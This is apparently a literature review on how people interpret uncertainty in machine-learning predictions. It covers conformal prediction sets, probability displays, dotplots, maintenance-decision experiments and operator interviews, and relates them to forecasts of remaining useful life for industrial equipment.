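People were significantly more accurate with the conformal lists than with lists that always had three classes. This held in all three tasks, even though the conformal lists left out the true class slightly more often. A longer list is more likely to contain the true class, but it leaves the user more classes to choose from. The fixed lists made people choose among three classes even when the model gave nearly all the probability to one, while a conformal list could contain only that class. Lists didn't always save time compared with having no help.

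No group in the experiment saw a single diagnosis with a percentage, so the experiment doesn't show that a list is better than that format. On the names task, the model's first choice alone was right 91 percent of the time. An earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues (2022) compared conformal sets with single predictions, but the researchers picked some of the images to highlight cases where the single prediction was wrong.

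A list can also show a probability for each class, but the format affects how people handle close calls. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies. A model ranked the replies and marked each with a decimal score or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the model ranked a wrong reply first and the correct one second.

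In one of these emails, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had yellow lights. Of the people who saw the lights, 88 percent chose correctly, compared with 66 percent of those who saw the scores. In the other, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, and the correct reply had a red light. Here 96 percent were right with scores and 84 percent with lights. The scores may have led people to treat a near-tie as a clear win, and the red light may have discouraged them from choosing a plausible answer. With only two such emails, the difference could also come from their content. Still, a developer who lists "inner-ring fault 57 percent, outer-ring fault 43 percent" should check whether mechanics consider the second fault.

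### Whether to show the number

The best argument for showing people a class probability is that they can then act on a small risk when missing it would do serious harm, as in the cancer diagnosis that Bhatt and colleagues describe. Most of these experiments couldn't test this because they scored every error equally. Accuracy scores count inspecting a sound engine as a mistake, so they probably understate how useful the probability is for maintenance.

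Users also say they want to see the probability. In Zukerman and Maruf's study, people said in 192 of 228 responses that information about uncertainty would help them make a better decision. On the visual puzzles, Cohen's team found that people rated probabilities as clearer than both kinds of explanation tested. These ratings are weak evidence that probabilities are useful, since accuracy on the puzzles didn't differ significantly between the formats.

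The case against showing class probabilities is that they have improved users' accuracy only slightly or not detectably, while a probability that is off by ten points can remove almost half of the benefit of the model's advice without most users noticing. Barbosa and colleagues found in 2022 that adding class probabilities to a model's labels for ambiguous animal pictures didn't significantly improve how well people's trust matched the model's reliability, and in some cases made people more skeptical.

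A written explanation may help users more than a probability on some tasks. On the logic questions, explanations from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5 percent, compared with 47 percent when people saw probabilities. On the visual puzzles, similar explanations gave no significant advantage, and people who saw them corrected only 16 percent of the model's errors. A fluent explanation seems most useful when the reader can check its reasoning, which a mechanic often can't do for a diagnosis based on vibration data.

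Software can also use the probability without displaying it, for instance by sending uncertain diagnoses to a specialist. This prevents mechanics from misreading the probability, but it still depends on the model having low confidence when it is wrong. It also means that the developer, rather than the mechanic, decides how much risk is acceptable. Mechanics who make that decision themselves need to see the probability, and the developer should first check its calibration on the equipment those mechanics service.

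## Experiments on decisions made with numeric forecasts

In most of the experiments on class probabilities, people chose a category and every error counted equally. Maintenance planners, like bus riders, often have to choose a time, and being late is usually worse than being early.

### Catching a bus

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 408 online workers in the United States decided when to leave for a bus stop. Each person made about 40 decisions in one of three scenarios. In one, participants imagined watching television at home before taking a bus to meet friends for brunch. They earned 8 coins for each minute of television and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. Leaving a minute later was therefore worth 22 coins, as long as they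 still caught the bus. If they missed it, they had to wait for a later one and lost time at brunch. The coins counted toward a bonus of about $1 to $2.40.

Each person saw the bus predictions in one of ten formats. The control group saw only the most likely arrival time. Three groups also read a sentence giving a time and the probability that the bus would arrive then or later, which was 60, 85 or 99 percent depending on the group. (The equivalent for the March engine would be "95 percent chance of lasting at least 27 cycles".) The other six formats were graphs:

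- a line marking the 50 and 95 percent intervals
- a probability curve, with or without its middle half marked
- a cumulative curve
- a quantile dotplot with 20 or 50 dots

After each decision, the computer drew an arrival time at random from the predicted distribution and showed the person the result.

Because luck affects any single result, the researchers scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a percentage of the best possible average. By the last decision, people with the 50-dot plot averaged 97 percent, about 5 points more than the control group. They were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points from one decision to the next, compared with about 7 in the control group.

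The cumulative curve did nearly as well as the 50-dot plot, and the 20-dot plot came third. The interval graph ranked eighth, ahead of only the 85 percent sentence and the single number. People shown dotplots or cumulative curves improved by about 5 points during the session, which averaged ten minutes, while those shown the 85 percent sentence hardly improved.

The other two sentences did almost as well as the 20-dot plot, so words aren't necessarily worse than graphs. Fernandes and colleagues think the problem is that a sentence gives only one probability, which may not be the one a person needs for the decision. Someone on the way to an important meeting may want a 99 percent chance of catching the bus, while 85 percent may be enough for a casual lunch. A graph of the whole distribution works for both. The researchers also suspect that people read 85 and 99 percent as about the same "high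 chance", and so took too much risk with the 85 percent sentence. They see no reason to think that 60 or 99 percent would always work better than 85.

No group saw the probability of a single event, such as the bus coming within the next eight minutes. The riders could choose any time, so a probability for one fixed time would have been less useful to them than to a planner whose next service date is already set.

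### Reading a dotplot of remaining life

A quantile dotplot divides a distribution into equal shares of probability and draws one dot for each. With 20 dots, each represents a 5 percent probability. The software finds the values at the 2.5th, 7.5th and 12.5th percentiles, and so on up to the 97.5th, then stacks dots that are close together.

The table shows two such plots turned on their side. One is for the March engine, whose remaining life follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 cycles and a standard deviation of 20. The other is for a new pump from the fleet where one pump in ten has a hidden defect.

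| Remaining life (cycles) | March engine | Pump that may be defective |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | | ●● |
| 20 to 29 | ● | |
| 30 to 39 | ●● | |
| 40 to 49 | ●●● | |
| 50 to 59 | ●●●● | |
| 60 to 69 | ●●●● | ●●● |
| 70 to 79 | ●●● | ●●●●●● |
| 80 to 89 | ●● | ●●●●●● |
| 90 to 99 | ● | ●●● |

If the engine's next service is 40 cycles away, the mechanic counts the dots before 40. Three of the 20 dots are there, so the chance of failure before the service is about 15 percent, close to the exact figure of 15.9 percent. If the service is 30 cycles away, one dot comes before it, so the chance is about 5 percent, compared with an exact figure of 6.7 percent. The mechanic doesn't need to know what a standard deviation is or guess how the values are spread.

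Two of the 20 dots in the pump's plot are far from the other 18, so the pump will probably either fail very early or last more than 60 cycles. Its 95 percent interval, 12 to 99 cycles, is correct but doesn't show this gap. The plot's accuracy, however, depends on the distribution used to draw it. If the developer had assumed a bell curve, the first dot would be at 31 cycles, and the plot wouldn't show the early failures.

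Dotplots also can't show very small risks. With 20 dots, a risk below 2.5 percent produces no dot, and with 50 dots the limit is 1 percent. Adding many more dots doesn't solve this on a small screen. Kay and colleagues (2016) found that people estimated probabilities more precisely from dotplots than from other graphs, but not when the plots had too many dots. An airline concerned about a 1-in-1,000 failure would still need the probability written as a number.

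A cumulative curve has no such gaps, though a very small risk is hard to see on it. Fernandes and colleagues used the version that starts at 100 percent and falls, so its height at any time is the chance that the bus hasn't come yet. For the March engine, the height would be the chance that it is still running, which is 93 percent at 30 cycles, 50 percent at 60 and 7 percent at 90. The bus riders did well with these curves, perhaps because the curve directly showed the chance that they could still catch the bus. Earlier research had suggested that the public would find such curves confusing, particularly when looking for the average.

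The bus experiment was easier than maintenance in two ways. The computer drew the arrival times from the same distributions that participants saw, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. After every decision, participants also learned when the bus came, while a planner who replaces a part early never finds out when it would have failed.

### Agreement with an uncertain model

Whether a distribution improves decisions also depends on how people combine it with their own judgment. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), 95 people estimated the monthly rents of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For each apartment, they first gave their own estimate from the floor area and number of bedrooms, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimate. They did this for three practice apartments and then seven more.

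The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either the prediction alone or one of four curves around it:

- a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of $80
- a wide bell curve with a standard deviation of $250
- a curve with a long tail on the right, also with a standard deviation of $250
- a curve with two equal peaks, again with a standard deviation of $250

Each curve's mean equaled the model's prediction and was marked with a dotted line. The researchers drew the curves by hand to get these shapes, so the curves didn't reflect the model's real errors.

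People's final estimates were closest to the model's prediction when they saw the narrow bell curve and farthest when they saw no curve. Estimates made with the wide curve or the one with two peaks were at least as close to the prediction as those made with no curve. McGrath and colleagues concluded that showing a distribution, whatever its shape or variance, raised agreement with the model, and called distributions an effective tool for persuading people to agree.

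This is a warning for anyone who wants users to rely on a model only as much as is justified. A wide curve should make people give more weight to their own knowledge, and one with two peaks should make them doubt the marked value in particular, because the model gives it very little probability. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a car that will sell for either $17,000 or $23,000, for which the average of $20,000 is a poor guide. The average life is also a poor guide in the fleet where half the pumps are defective. If the graph mainly makes the model look more thorough, a planner might schedule work around that average with more confidence than without it.

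The evidence for persuasion is suggestive at best. Each group had only about 19 people, and the five groups didn't differ significantly in final agreement (p = 0.07) or in how far people moved from their first estimate to their second (p = 0.17). The experiment also can't show whether agreeing was a mistake, because the researchers treated the model's prediction as the true rent when they awarded the prizes. The participants weren't typical end users either. Two thirds said they had a strong understanding of probability, and about half had worked with machine learning many times or on a large project. If people with that background don't discount a two-peaked forecast, others may not either.

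In *Approaches to displaying information to assist decisions under uncertainty*, which tested three ways of presenting cost forecasts, decision makers tended to reduce a range of possible outcomes to a single estimate. A fan diagram, in which shaded bands spread out as the forecast goes further into the future, prompted 75 percent of participants to consider the uncertainty, though considering it doesn't guarantee a better decision.

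Simple displays can be enough for some decisions. McGrath and colleagues describe a game in which players decided when to salt roads before snow. Players earned more when forecasts had error bars, but adding explicit probabilities did not increase their earnings further. In a farming game that depended on weather forecasts, players also earned more with uncertainty information, and did best with a display simpler than the full distribution. The advantage of dotplots over intervals in the bus experiment may therefore not apply to every task.

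### Advice about prices

Two experiments from 2026 tested advice on house prices or salaries. Both involve ranges, but neither tested a model's prediction interval.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested explanations of an AI's house-price predictions on 236 people. Some saw no explanation, and some saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Others saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes changes to the house that would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000. These explanations gave either a single value for each feature or a range, as in "if the living area were between 90 and 100 square metres". The ranges apply to the house's features and don't express uncertainty about the price.

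The group with ranges estimated the true prices more accurately than the group with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the researchers' adjusted scale. When participants could later choose between relying on the AI and relying on themselves, the group with ranges chose the AI more often. This extra reliance disappeared in cases where the researchers hid three of the ten features. Participants who had seen ranges were no better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house.

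Röber and colleagues call the range explanations superior, but only the comparison with no explanation was significant, not the differences between types of explanation. The study gives no reason to expect that a prediction interval would have the same effect. If RUL software displayed "60 cycles left" beside a range of oil temperatures that would have changed the prediction, users would need clear labels to tell that range from an interval for remaining life.

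Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, had 330 online workers estimate house prices or salaries using comparables, which are similar cases whose true values are known. For each price or salary, participants stated their own uncertainty by setting the lower and upper ends of a range that they were 90 percent confident contained the true value.

One group saw only the comparables. A second also saw a trend line fitted to them, and a third saw each comparable's value adjusted for its differences from the case in question. A fourth could follow the adjustment step by step as the AI's prediction changed with each feature. The fourth group gave significantly narrower ranges, and the midpoints of their ranges had significantly smaller errors. Accuracy improved when people had two comparables instead of one, but fell slightly when they had four instead of three.

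People based their ranges largely on how closely the examples agreed. One participant in a preliminary study said that small differences between the adjusted values gave "greater confidence". Relying on this agreement is risky because the step-by-step adjustments follow the AI's predictions. If the AI is wrong about a house, the adjusted values can all be close to the same wrong price, much as networks trained on the same data can make the same error. In this experiment, narrower ranges came with smaller errors, so people's confidence was partly justified.

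Zhang and colleagues didn't use coverage as a measure of success, so it's unclear whether the narrower ranges contained the true value 90 percent of the time. The bonus also depended partly on the width of the range, which could have encouraged people to give narrower ranges than they believed. To combine accuracy and width in one score, the researchers assumed that each person's belief followed a bell curve. Under this assumption, someone who answers "40 to 80" has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 12. If the person considered every value in the range equally likely, as many of Rinne and Mazzocco's students seemed to with rainfall, the score would give too much credit for true values near the middle and too little for those near the ends.

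### Deciding when to service a machine

The experiment closest to real maintenance decisions used event probabilities. In *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, Tan and Basten (2026) gave 180 students in China an imaginary machine that became more likely to fail at each stage. They saw the current probability of failure and decided whether to pay for preventive maintenance or wait. Either maintenance or a failure ended the round. Each student played 20 rounds for real money.

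A simple rule gives the highest average payoff. Let b be the benefit from each stage, a the cost of maintenance, A the loss from a failure and p the probability of failure. Maintaining the machine now costs a. Waiting one stage and then maintaining it has an expected value of −pA + (1 − p)(b − a). The two options are equally good when

p = b / (A + b − a),

so the owner should wait while the probability is below this value and act once it is above. In the experiment, a and b were both 1, so the threshold was simply 1/A. A failure that cost 10 called for action at 10 percent, and one that cost 4 called for action at 25 percent. How fast the machine deteriorated made no difference to the threshold.

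The table compares this rule with what the students did. Their threshold is the midpoint between the probability at which they acted and the probability one stage earlier.

| Loss from failure | Largest rise in probability per stage | Best threshold | Students' average threshold | Students' average payoff | Payoff under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 10% | 14.9% | 1.05 | 1.62 |
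| 6 | 5 points | 17% | 15.8% | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 5 points | 25% | 17.3% | 3.62 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 10 points | 25% | 23.9% | 1.90 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 15 points | 25% | 27.4% | 0.99 | 1.27 |

When the loss from a failure rose from 4 to 10, the students lowered their threshold by only 2.4 points instead of 15. They acted too late when the loss was large, and their machines failed in 40 percent of rounds, compared with 18 percent under the best rule. When the loss was small, they acted too early. They also responded to the speed of deterioration, which they should have ignored.

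Tan and Basten found that the number of stages already played influenced the decision. To separate this effect from that of the rising failure probability, they ran another experiment with 49 people in which the chance of failure stayed at 10 percent. The loss from a failure was 4 or 6, so maintenance was never worth paying for. Participants still paid for it in 24 percent of rounds with the smaller loss and 33 percent with the larger one, most often at the eighth and sixth stages. Tan and Basten attribute such behavior mainly to anticipated regret, along with loss aversion and a distorted sense of probability.

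Thirty-nine researchers and practitioners in condition-based maintenance played the original game at a workshop, without payment. They didn't respond significantly to the size of the loss either, but did respond to the speed of deterioration. Each group had only seven or eight people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate response to the loss.

The students acted at the wrong time even though they had the exact chance of failure, with no interval to interpret and no calibration error. They did not have the threshold to compare it with. Software could display the threshold alongside the probability, as in "7 percent chance of failure before the next service; service now if above 5 percent". The experiment didn't test such a display, and Tan and Basten call for research on how the format of the information affects decisions.

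*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) tested whether explaining a model's diagnosis helps the people using it. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed. They always had a table of probabilities for the three states. Adding the weight of each sensor reading, the model's decision rules or both had no significant effect on their accuracy, their trust in the model or their reliance on it. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it didn't compare the probabilities with any other way of stating uncertainty.

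### What an experiment with RUL forecasts would need

A literature search in December 2026 found no controlled experiment that gave people RUL forecasts in different formats and measured their maintenance decisions. *Behavioral Maintenance Management* (van Oudenhoven, 2025) describes plans for similar research at Eindhoven University of Technology, including online experiments that vary the format of maintenance advice and how much control people have, followed by field experiments with companies. Any results are most likely to be in *Human-Centric Predictive Maintenance* (2025), an Eindhoven doctoral thesis with the same supervisors.

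A useful experiment would give every group the same predictive distribution and vary only the format. The formats should include a single number, a 95 percent interval, the chance of failure before the next service, and a dotplot or cumulative curve. Some of the distributions should be skewed or have two peaks, because an interval is most likely to mislead in those cases.

The costs should vary too. Suppose the March engine's next service is 30 cycles away, and the planner can service it now or wait. If a failure costs 10 times as much as an early service, the planner should act when the risk exceeds 10 percent. If it costs 20 times as much, the limit is 5 percent. The engine's risk is 6.7 percent, so the planner should wait in the first case and service the engine now in the second. The 95 percent interval, 21 to 99 cycles, includes 30 in both cases, so the planner can't tell from the interval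 alone which decision is right. The planner can tell from the event probability, but only by paying more attention to the costs than Tan and Basten's students did. In other rounds, participants should be free to choose any service date, which would favor a dotplot or curve over a probability for one date.

Scoring decisions by expected payoff, as in the bus experiment, would remove most of the effect of luck. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* recommends comparing people with benchmark strategies, and notes that research on conformal methods has prioritized coverage over decision quality. One benchmark could be the rule of servicing the engine whenever the next service date falls inside the interval. If people given an interval did no better than this rule, they would gain nothing from the rest of the range.

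Participants should receive only the feedback a real workshop would get, so they would never learn when a part they replaced early would have failed. Some groups should also see forecasts that understate the uncertainty, to test whether any format helps people notice the error.

Finding enough maintenance staff may be the hardest part of such an experiment. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the experiment would need about 63 people per format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two formats. Having each person use several formats would reduce that number, but what they learned from one format could affect how they read the next.

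## Interviews and field studies with operators, drivers and planners

Few researchers have asked industrial staff how they read a stated uncertainty, and the existing studies are small. One of the studies closest to maintenance is *Designing for Uncertainty in AI* (Ljungberg and Kjellberg, 2026), a master's thesis written at Chalmers University of Technology in collaboration with the engineering company ABB. Ljungberg and Kjellberg interviewed six operators at Holmen's Braviken paper mill in Sweden about how they handle uncertain situations, then designed a forecasting display and tried it out with four operators.

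The display was for bleaching, in which operators add a chemical to the pulp to make brighter paper. The newly bleached pulp takes 3 to 14 hours to replace the old pulp in the storage towers, depending on how full the towers are. If operators start too late, the mill may have to sell the paper as a lower grade, which costs much more than the chemicals wasted by starting too early. They therefore start early on purpose, much as a planner might service an engine early. A reliable forecast of the pulp's brightness would let them start later.

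The mill's operators currently use a fixed table, which they call the recipe. Experienced operators often depart from it, while newer ones follow it closely or ask colleagues. Larger decisions usually involve the shift leader. In most of the experiments described earlier, one person read a forecast and decided alone. At the mill, an operator may have to explain the forecast to someone else, which is probably easier with a plain sentence than with a graph.

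### What "42 percent confidence" leaves out

The prototype showed the brightness forecast as a line with a blurred band around it. It also showed a confidence of 42 percent, as a number and on a gauge. Most of the four operators took the percentage as the chance that the forecast would match the outcome, which Ljungberg and Kjellberg consider the correct interpretation.

But brightness is continuous, so a forecast will almost never match it exactly, and the chance of a match is undefined until someone specifies how close the forecast must be. Likewise, the March engine's forecast is 60 cycles with a standard deviation of 20, and the "confidence" in that forecast could be almost any number, depending on the margin allowed.

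| What counts as a match | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Within half a cycle of 60 | 2% |
| Within 5 cycles | 20% |
| Within 11 cycles | 42% |
| Within 20 cycles | 68% |
| Within 39 cycles | 95% |

A developer could raise the displayed confidence from 42 to 95 percent by choosing a wider tolerance, without improving the model. A class probability doesn't have this problem, because a diagnosis of "inner-ring fault" is either right or wrong.

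Even with a stated tolerance, the number may not help with the decision. Suppose the forecast brightness is 2 units above the customer's target, and outcomes follow a bell curve around the forecast with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The chance that the outcome will be within 0.55 units of the forecast is 42 percent, but the chance that the pulp will reach the target is 98 percent. An operator who saw only the 42 percent figure might start bleaching early unnecessarily.

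The operators noticed part of this problem. One said that a confidence number alone "doesn't say much without contexts", and participants wanted to know whether the forecast was within an acceptable range of the target. Ljungberg and Kjellberg added the desired outcome to the display and explained the confidence score more fully, but they made these changes after the last test with operators.

One participant thought that a forecast with 42 percent confidence was still more reliable than the mill's manual method. The participant may be right, but the study can't confirm it, because the prototype used fictitious data and nobody measured how often the manual method comes equally close.

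### Reasons and past accuracy

The operators also wanted to know why the system was uncertain, for instance whether it had too little data, whether the raw material varied with the season, or whether the sensors needed calibration. An operator can have a sensor recalibrated but can't do much about seasonal variation in wood.

One operator said that the mill didn't calibrate its sensors often and that he would find it hard to trust any system that relied on them. A confidence score may not reflect this problem, because if a sensor drifts after training, the model can treat the wrong readings as normal and still produce a high score.

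Operators in both rounds wanted to see which measurements the model used so they could compare its reasoning with their own. Seeing these measurements may make operators more willing to use a forecast, but it won't necessarily improve their decisions. In the experiment by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues, explanations of a model's diagnoses did not significantly affect chemical engineering students' accuracy.

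All four operators in the final evaluation valued a separate page that compared past forecasts with what had happened. One called it the most helpful feature because it would help adjust the recipes. The mill's current systems make it hard to review past decisions and their results.

In the first round of interviews, one operator had objected to such a page. He said conditions at the mill always change, so showing past accuracy "would give a false sense of security". His objection resembles the main weakness of conformal guarantees, which hold only if new cases are like the old ones. Ljungberg and Kjellberg responded that the page should count only forecasts made under the same conditions as the current one. This makes the record more relevant but shorter, and a success rate based on ten similar batches is very imprecise. The page should therefore show the number of batches as well as the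 rate.

The page also highlights forecasts that were right despite low confidence or wrong despite high confidence. A calibrated system should produce both, but users could easily take them as signs of a fault. Operators would need to see the success rate at each confidence level to check calibration.

Research on framing suggests stating both the good and the bad outcome, as in "90 percent chance of reaching the target, 10 percent chance of missing it". Ljungberg and Kjellberg dropped this guideline without testing it on operators. In workshops with ten designers, researchers and engineering students, most participants found it hard to turn into a design, and the operators hadn't asked for it. Neither finding is good evidence that the guideline wouldn't help, especially since a sentence like the one above is easy to write.

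The final evaluation is weak evidence about how well the display works. Three of the four operators had more than 20 years' experience, and none had used a predictive system before. They mostly stayed silent when asked to think aloud, and several seemed confused by the idea of AI. On a scale from −2 to +2, they gave the display an average of 0.9 for usefulness and 0.67 for being clear and trustworthy, though one operator's ratings were all negative. Nobody used the display to make a real decision, and the evaluation didn't compare it with another display.

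Accuracy may matter more to operators than how a system presents its uncertainty. An operator at another company, Södra Cell, told Ljungberg and Kjellberg that staff there had removed an earlier predictive system because its forecasts were wrong too often.

### Uncertainty bands in the control room

The thesis built on EXPLAIN, a larger project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. The project designed displays to explain AI predictions to industrial staff. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, describes a display for flotation, which separates minerals from crushed ore. The display showed the forecast with an uncertainty band, along with sensor trends, similar past situations and a list of alternative models.

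The guidebook says only that participants "varied in grasping the concept of uncertainty bands", without giving their number or describing their mistakes. Ljungberg and Kjellberg write more strongly that operators had difficulty interpreting the project's uncertainty graphics and often found them not intuitive enough. Without more detail, readers can't tell whether people misjudged the probabilities inside the band or didn't realize that it showed uncertainty, and a developer would need different remedies for these two problems.

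Some of the difficulty may have come from other parts of the display. Participants said past cases were helpful, but found them confusing when the display drew the old trends over the current data. An uncertainty band adds another element to a graph that may already be crowded.

The paper mill's blurred band did somewhat better. Several of the four operators found it intuitive, and one correctly described it as the margin in which the outcome might fall, but another didn't understand the colors around the curve. Four people are too few to show that blurring helps. In Savelli and Joslyn's much larger experiments, some people misread a temperature range even when its ends were blurred.

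EXPLAIN Project recommends that forecasting systems state their uncertainty explicitly, because a forecast without it can mislead operators. The advice is sensible, but the project's evaluation doesn't show that uncertainty bands are a good way to follow it.

### A range as room to negotiate

Members of the public disagree about whether they want a prediction to include a range. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. Participants imagined using AI for tasks such as pricing their house or checking their risk of diabetes, and chose among paper cards with different kinds of information. One card for the house task showed a predicted price of $650,000, a range from $638,000 to $662,000 and a level of uncertainty.

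Some participants liked the range because it left them room to adjust and negotiate. One would have asked for $662,000 to get a higher price, or $638,000 to sell quickly. Others preferred a single number or a narrow range. One thought a range showed "too much fluctuation", while another took a narrow range as a sign that the AI had enough data.

The seller who planned to choose between the two ends misunderstood the range. A prediction interval describes the prices a buyer might end up paying, not whether a house listed at the lower end will sell faster. The mistake would probably do little harm in a negotiation, where the asking price is only a starting point, but it could do much more in maintenance. A manager who read "21 to 99 cycles" as a range of acceptable service dates might choose 90, by which time the engine would have a 93 percent chance of having failed.

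Some participants in Jin and colleagues' study couldn't work out what the uncertainty level meant until a researcher explained it. Almost all understood a classifier's accuracy, but many had trouble with the margin of error for a predicted number. This suggests that users may need more help with regression than with classification. But the researchers may have added to the confusion by using "likelihood", "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably.

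A few participants wanted to see the single prediction first and the range only on request, since they needed time to understand the numbers. This would keep the screen simple, but people who never asked for the range would act on the prediction alone. Participants were stating preferences about hypothetical decisions, so the interviews can't show how many would ask for the range.

### A week of earnings forecasts

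People who use a forecast every day can compare it with what happens. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied this with 51 drivers who worked for ride and delivery apps in four American cities. A scheduling tool recommended when each driver should work and estimated their earnings. The drivers could use it on seven days within two weeks and were free to ignore its advice.

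The researchers showed each driver one of four displays. The first gave a single figure for each hour and for the week. The second replaced the weekly total with daily totals. The third added a low and a high estimate to each figure, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth had the same ranges but more cautious wording, replacing "it is estimated that you will earn" with what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average.

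Before the drivers started work, ranges increased their trust. Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce both trust and reliance, because ranges make possible errors visible.

| Display | Trust before use | Trust during use | Trust after use | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single figures, weekly total | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 0.32 |
| Single figures, daily totals | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 0.60 |
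| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges, cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 0.59 |

Trust is rated on a scale from 1 to 5. The surveys asked different questions at each stage, so the numbers can be compared only within a column. The last three columns come from statistical models that also accounted for how drivers' earnings compared with the estimates or with their own expectations.

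Before using the tool, drivers who saw ranges trusted it more than those who saw single figures with a weekly total (p = 0.028). The two groups didn't differ significantly during or after use. Chen and colleagues think the ranges initially seemed to add useful information. The cautious wording removed this early advantage in trust, perhaps by drawing attention to possible errors. It also replaced "you" with "a driver", which may have made the estimate seem less relevant.

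The drivers who saw daily totals or cautious wording didn't report high trust, but they relied on the tool significantly more than those who saw the first display. However, the researchers counted drivers as no longer relying on the tool if they wanted to use it less, paused it or didn't complete the next day's survey. Eighteen of the 51 drivers left the study early, so the measure partly reflects who kept answering surveys.

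These results are suggestive at best. Each group had only about 13 drivers, and none of the differences between displays had a p-value below about 0.008, the threshold under a strict correction for six pairwise comparisons. The analysis covered trust and reliance but didn't test whether any display helped drivers earn more.

Drivers trusted the tool more, and were more likely to keep using it, after days when they thought they had earned at least as much as it had estimated. Chen and colleagues call this perceived accuracy, but an estimate that was far too low would also count as accurate by this definition. A developer who cared only about trust could therefore increase it by making pessimistic forecasts. In maintenance, forecasts that always underestimated remaining life would rarely lead to a failure in service, and staff might trust them while replacing parts with plenty of life left.

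Interviews with seven of the drivers help explain how they used the ranges. Of the four who had seen them, three liked them and paid at least somewhat more attention to the high estimate than to the average. One driver lost trust in the tool largely because the low estimates seemed too low. He and another driver found it hard to believe that anyone could earn so little, although about a tenth of the past earnings were below that level.

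Both drivers could have been right about their own prospects, because the estimates pooled the earnings of many drivers in the same city, and a skilled driver may rarely have an hour as bad as the worst tenth. A mechanic could object in the same way to a fleet-based interval for an engine that has had unusually good care, if the model has no data on that care.

Three of the seven drivers used the estimates as goals. This can motivate a driver, who can work harder to reach a target, but a manager can't extend an engine's life by treating the upper end of its predicted interval as a goal.

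Three of the drivers also said that their results in the first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. In that time, drivers can learn very little about the quality of a range that should miss one time in five. A new RUL program could likewise lose its users after one early miss, even if its intervals had the right coverage.

### Planning aircraft maintenance

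Maintenance planners also have to consider how changing one aircraft's service date affects the others. Ribeiro, Andrade and colleagues (2022) turned this problem into a game in *Playful Probes for Design Interaction with Machine Learning* to find out how a planning tool should present RUL. Two experts in aircraft maintenance management, neither of them a daily planner, took part in a 74-minute online workshop.

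The players saw a schedule with colored blocks for flights and maintenance. Some maintenance jobs had a fixed due date, some had an RUL estimate, and some had both or neither. A new RUL estimate then meant that one aircraft needed work earlier, so the players had to move other maintenance and give some of that aircraft's flights to other planes.

The cost of acting early depends on which planes are free that week, so the fixed amounts used in most experiments are less realistic. A planner may be willing to service an engine at a 3 percent risk when a spare aircraft is available, but prefer to wait until the risk is 6 percent when there is none. Software that shows only a recommended date hides this choice, whereas a curve of the risk by each date would let the planner weigh the risk against the schedule.

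Ribeiro and colleagues gave the RUL estimates 90 percent confidence, partly to provoke a discussion about how to show uncertainty in a way that supports decisions. The label "90 percent confidence" is ambiguous. For the March engine, it could refer to a one-sided bound of 34 cycles or to a two-sided interval that starts at 27. Someone who thought the percentage applied to the central forecast might wait until cycle 60, when the risk is 50 percent.

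Based on the workshop, the researchers proposed showing a component's condition as a predicted trajectory over time. This would let planners see how the component is approaching its limit, but it would also bring back the uncertainty bands that some of EXPLAIN's participants struggled with. The workshop was a single session with two participants, which is enough to suggest designs, but testing whether planners make better schedules with those designs would require many more people.

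### A legal duty to make output interpretable

European law can also affect how suppliers present predictions. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook quotes Article 13 of the EU's AI Act from a 2023 European Parliament page that predates the Act's adoption. In that wording, high-risk AI systems must be transparent enough "to enable users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". The guidebook also quotes Article 14, on human oversight, which says that people must be able to interpret the output correctly. It describes many of these requirements as directly relevant to safety-related industrial uses, though they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

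The quoted passages set a goal but don't specify how to express uncertainty. A supplier could try to meet the goal with an interval, an event probability or a graph. But "42 percent confidence" in a brightness forecast, or "90 percent confidence" in an RUL, would be hard to defend under such a standard unless the supplier also said what the percentage refers to, because even an expert needs that information to interpret it correctly.
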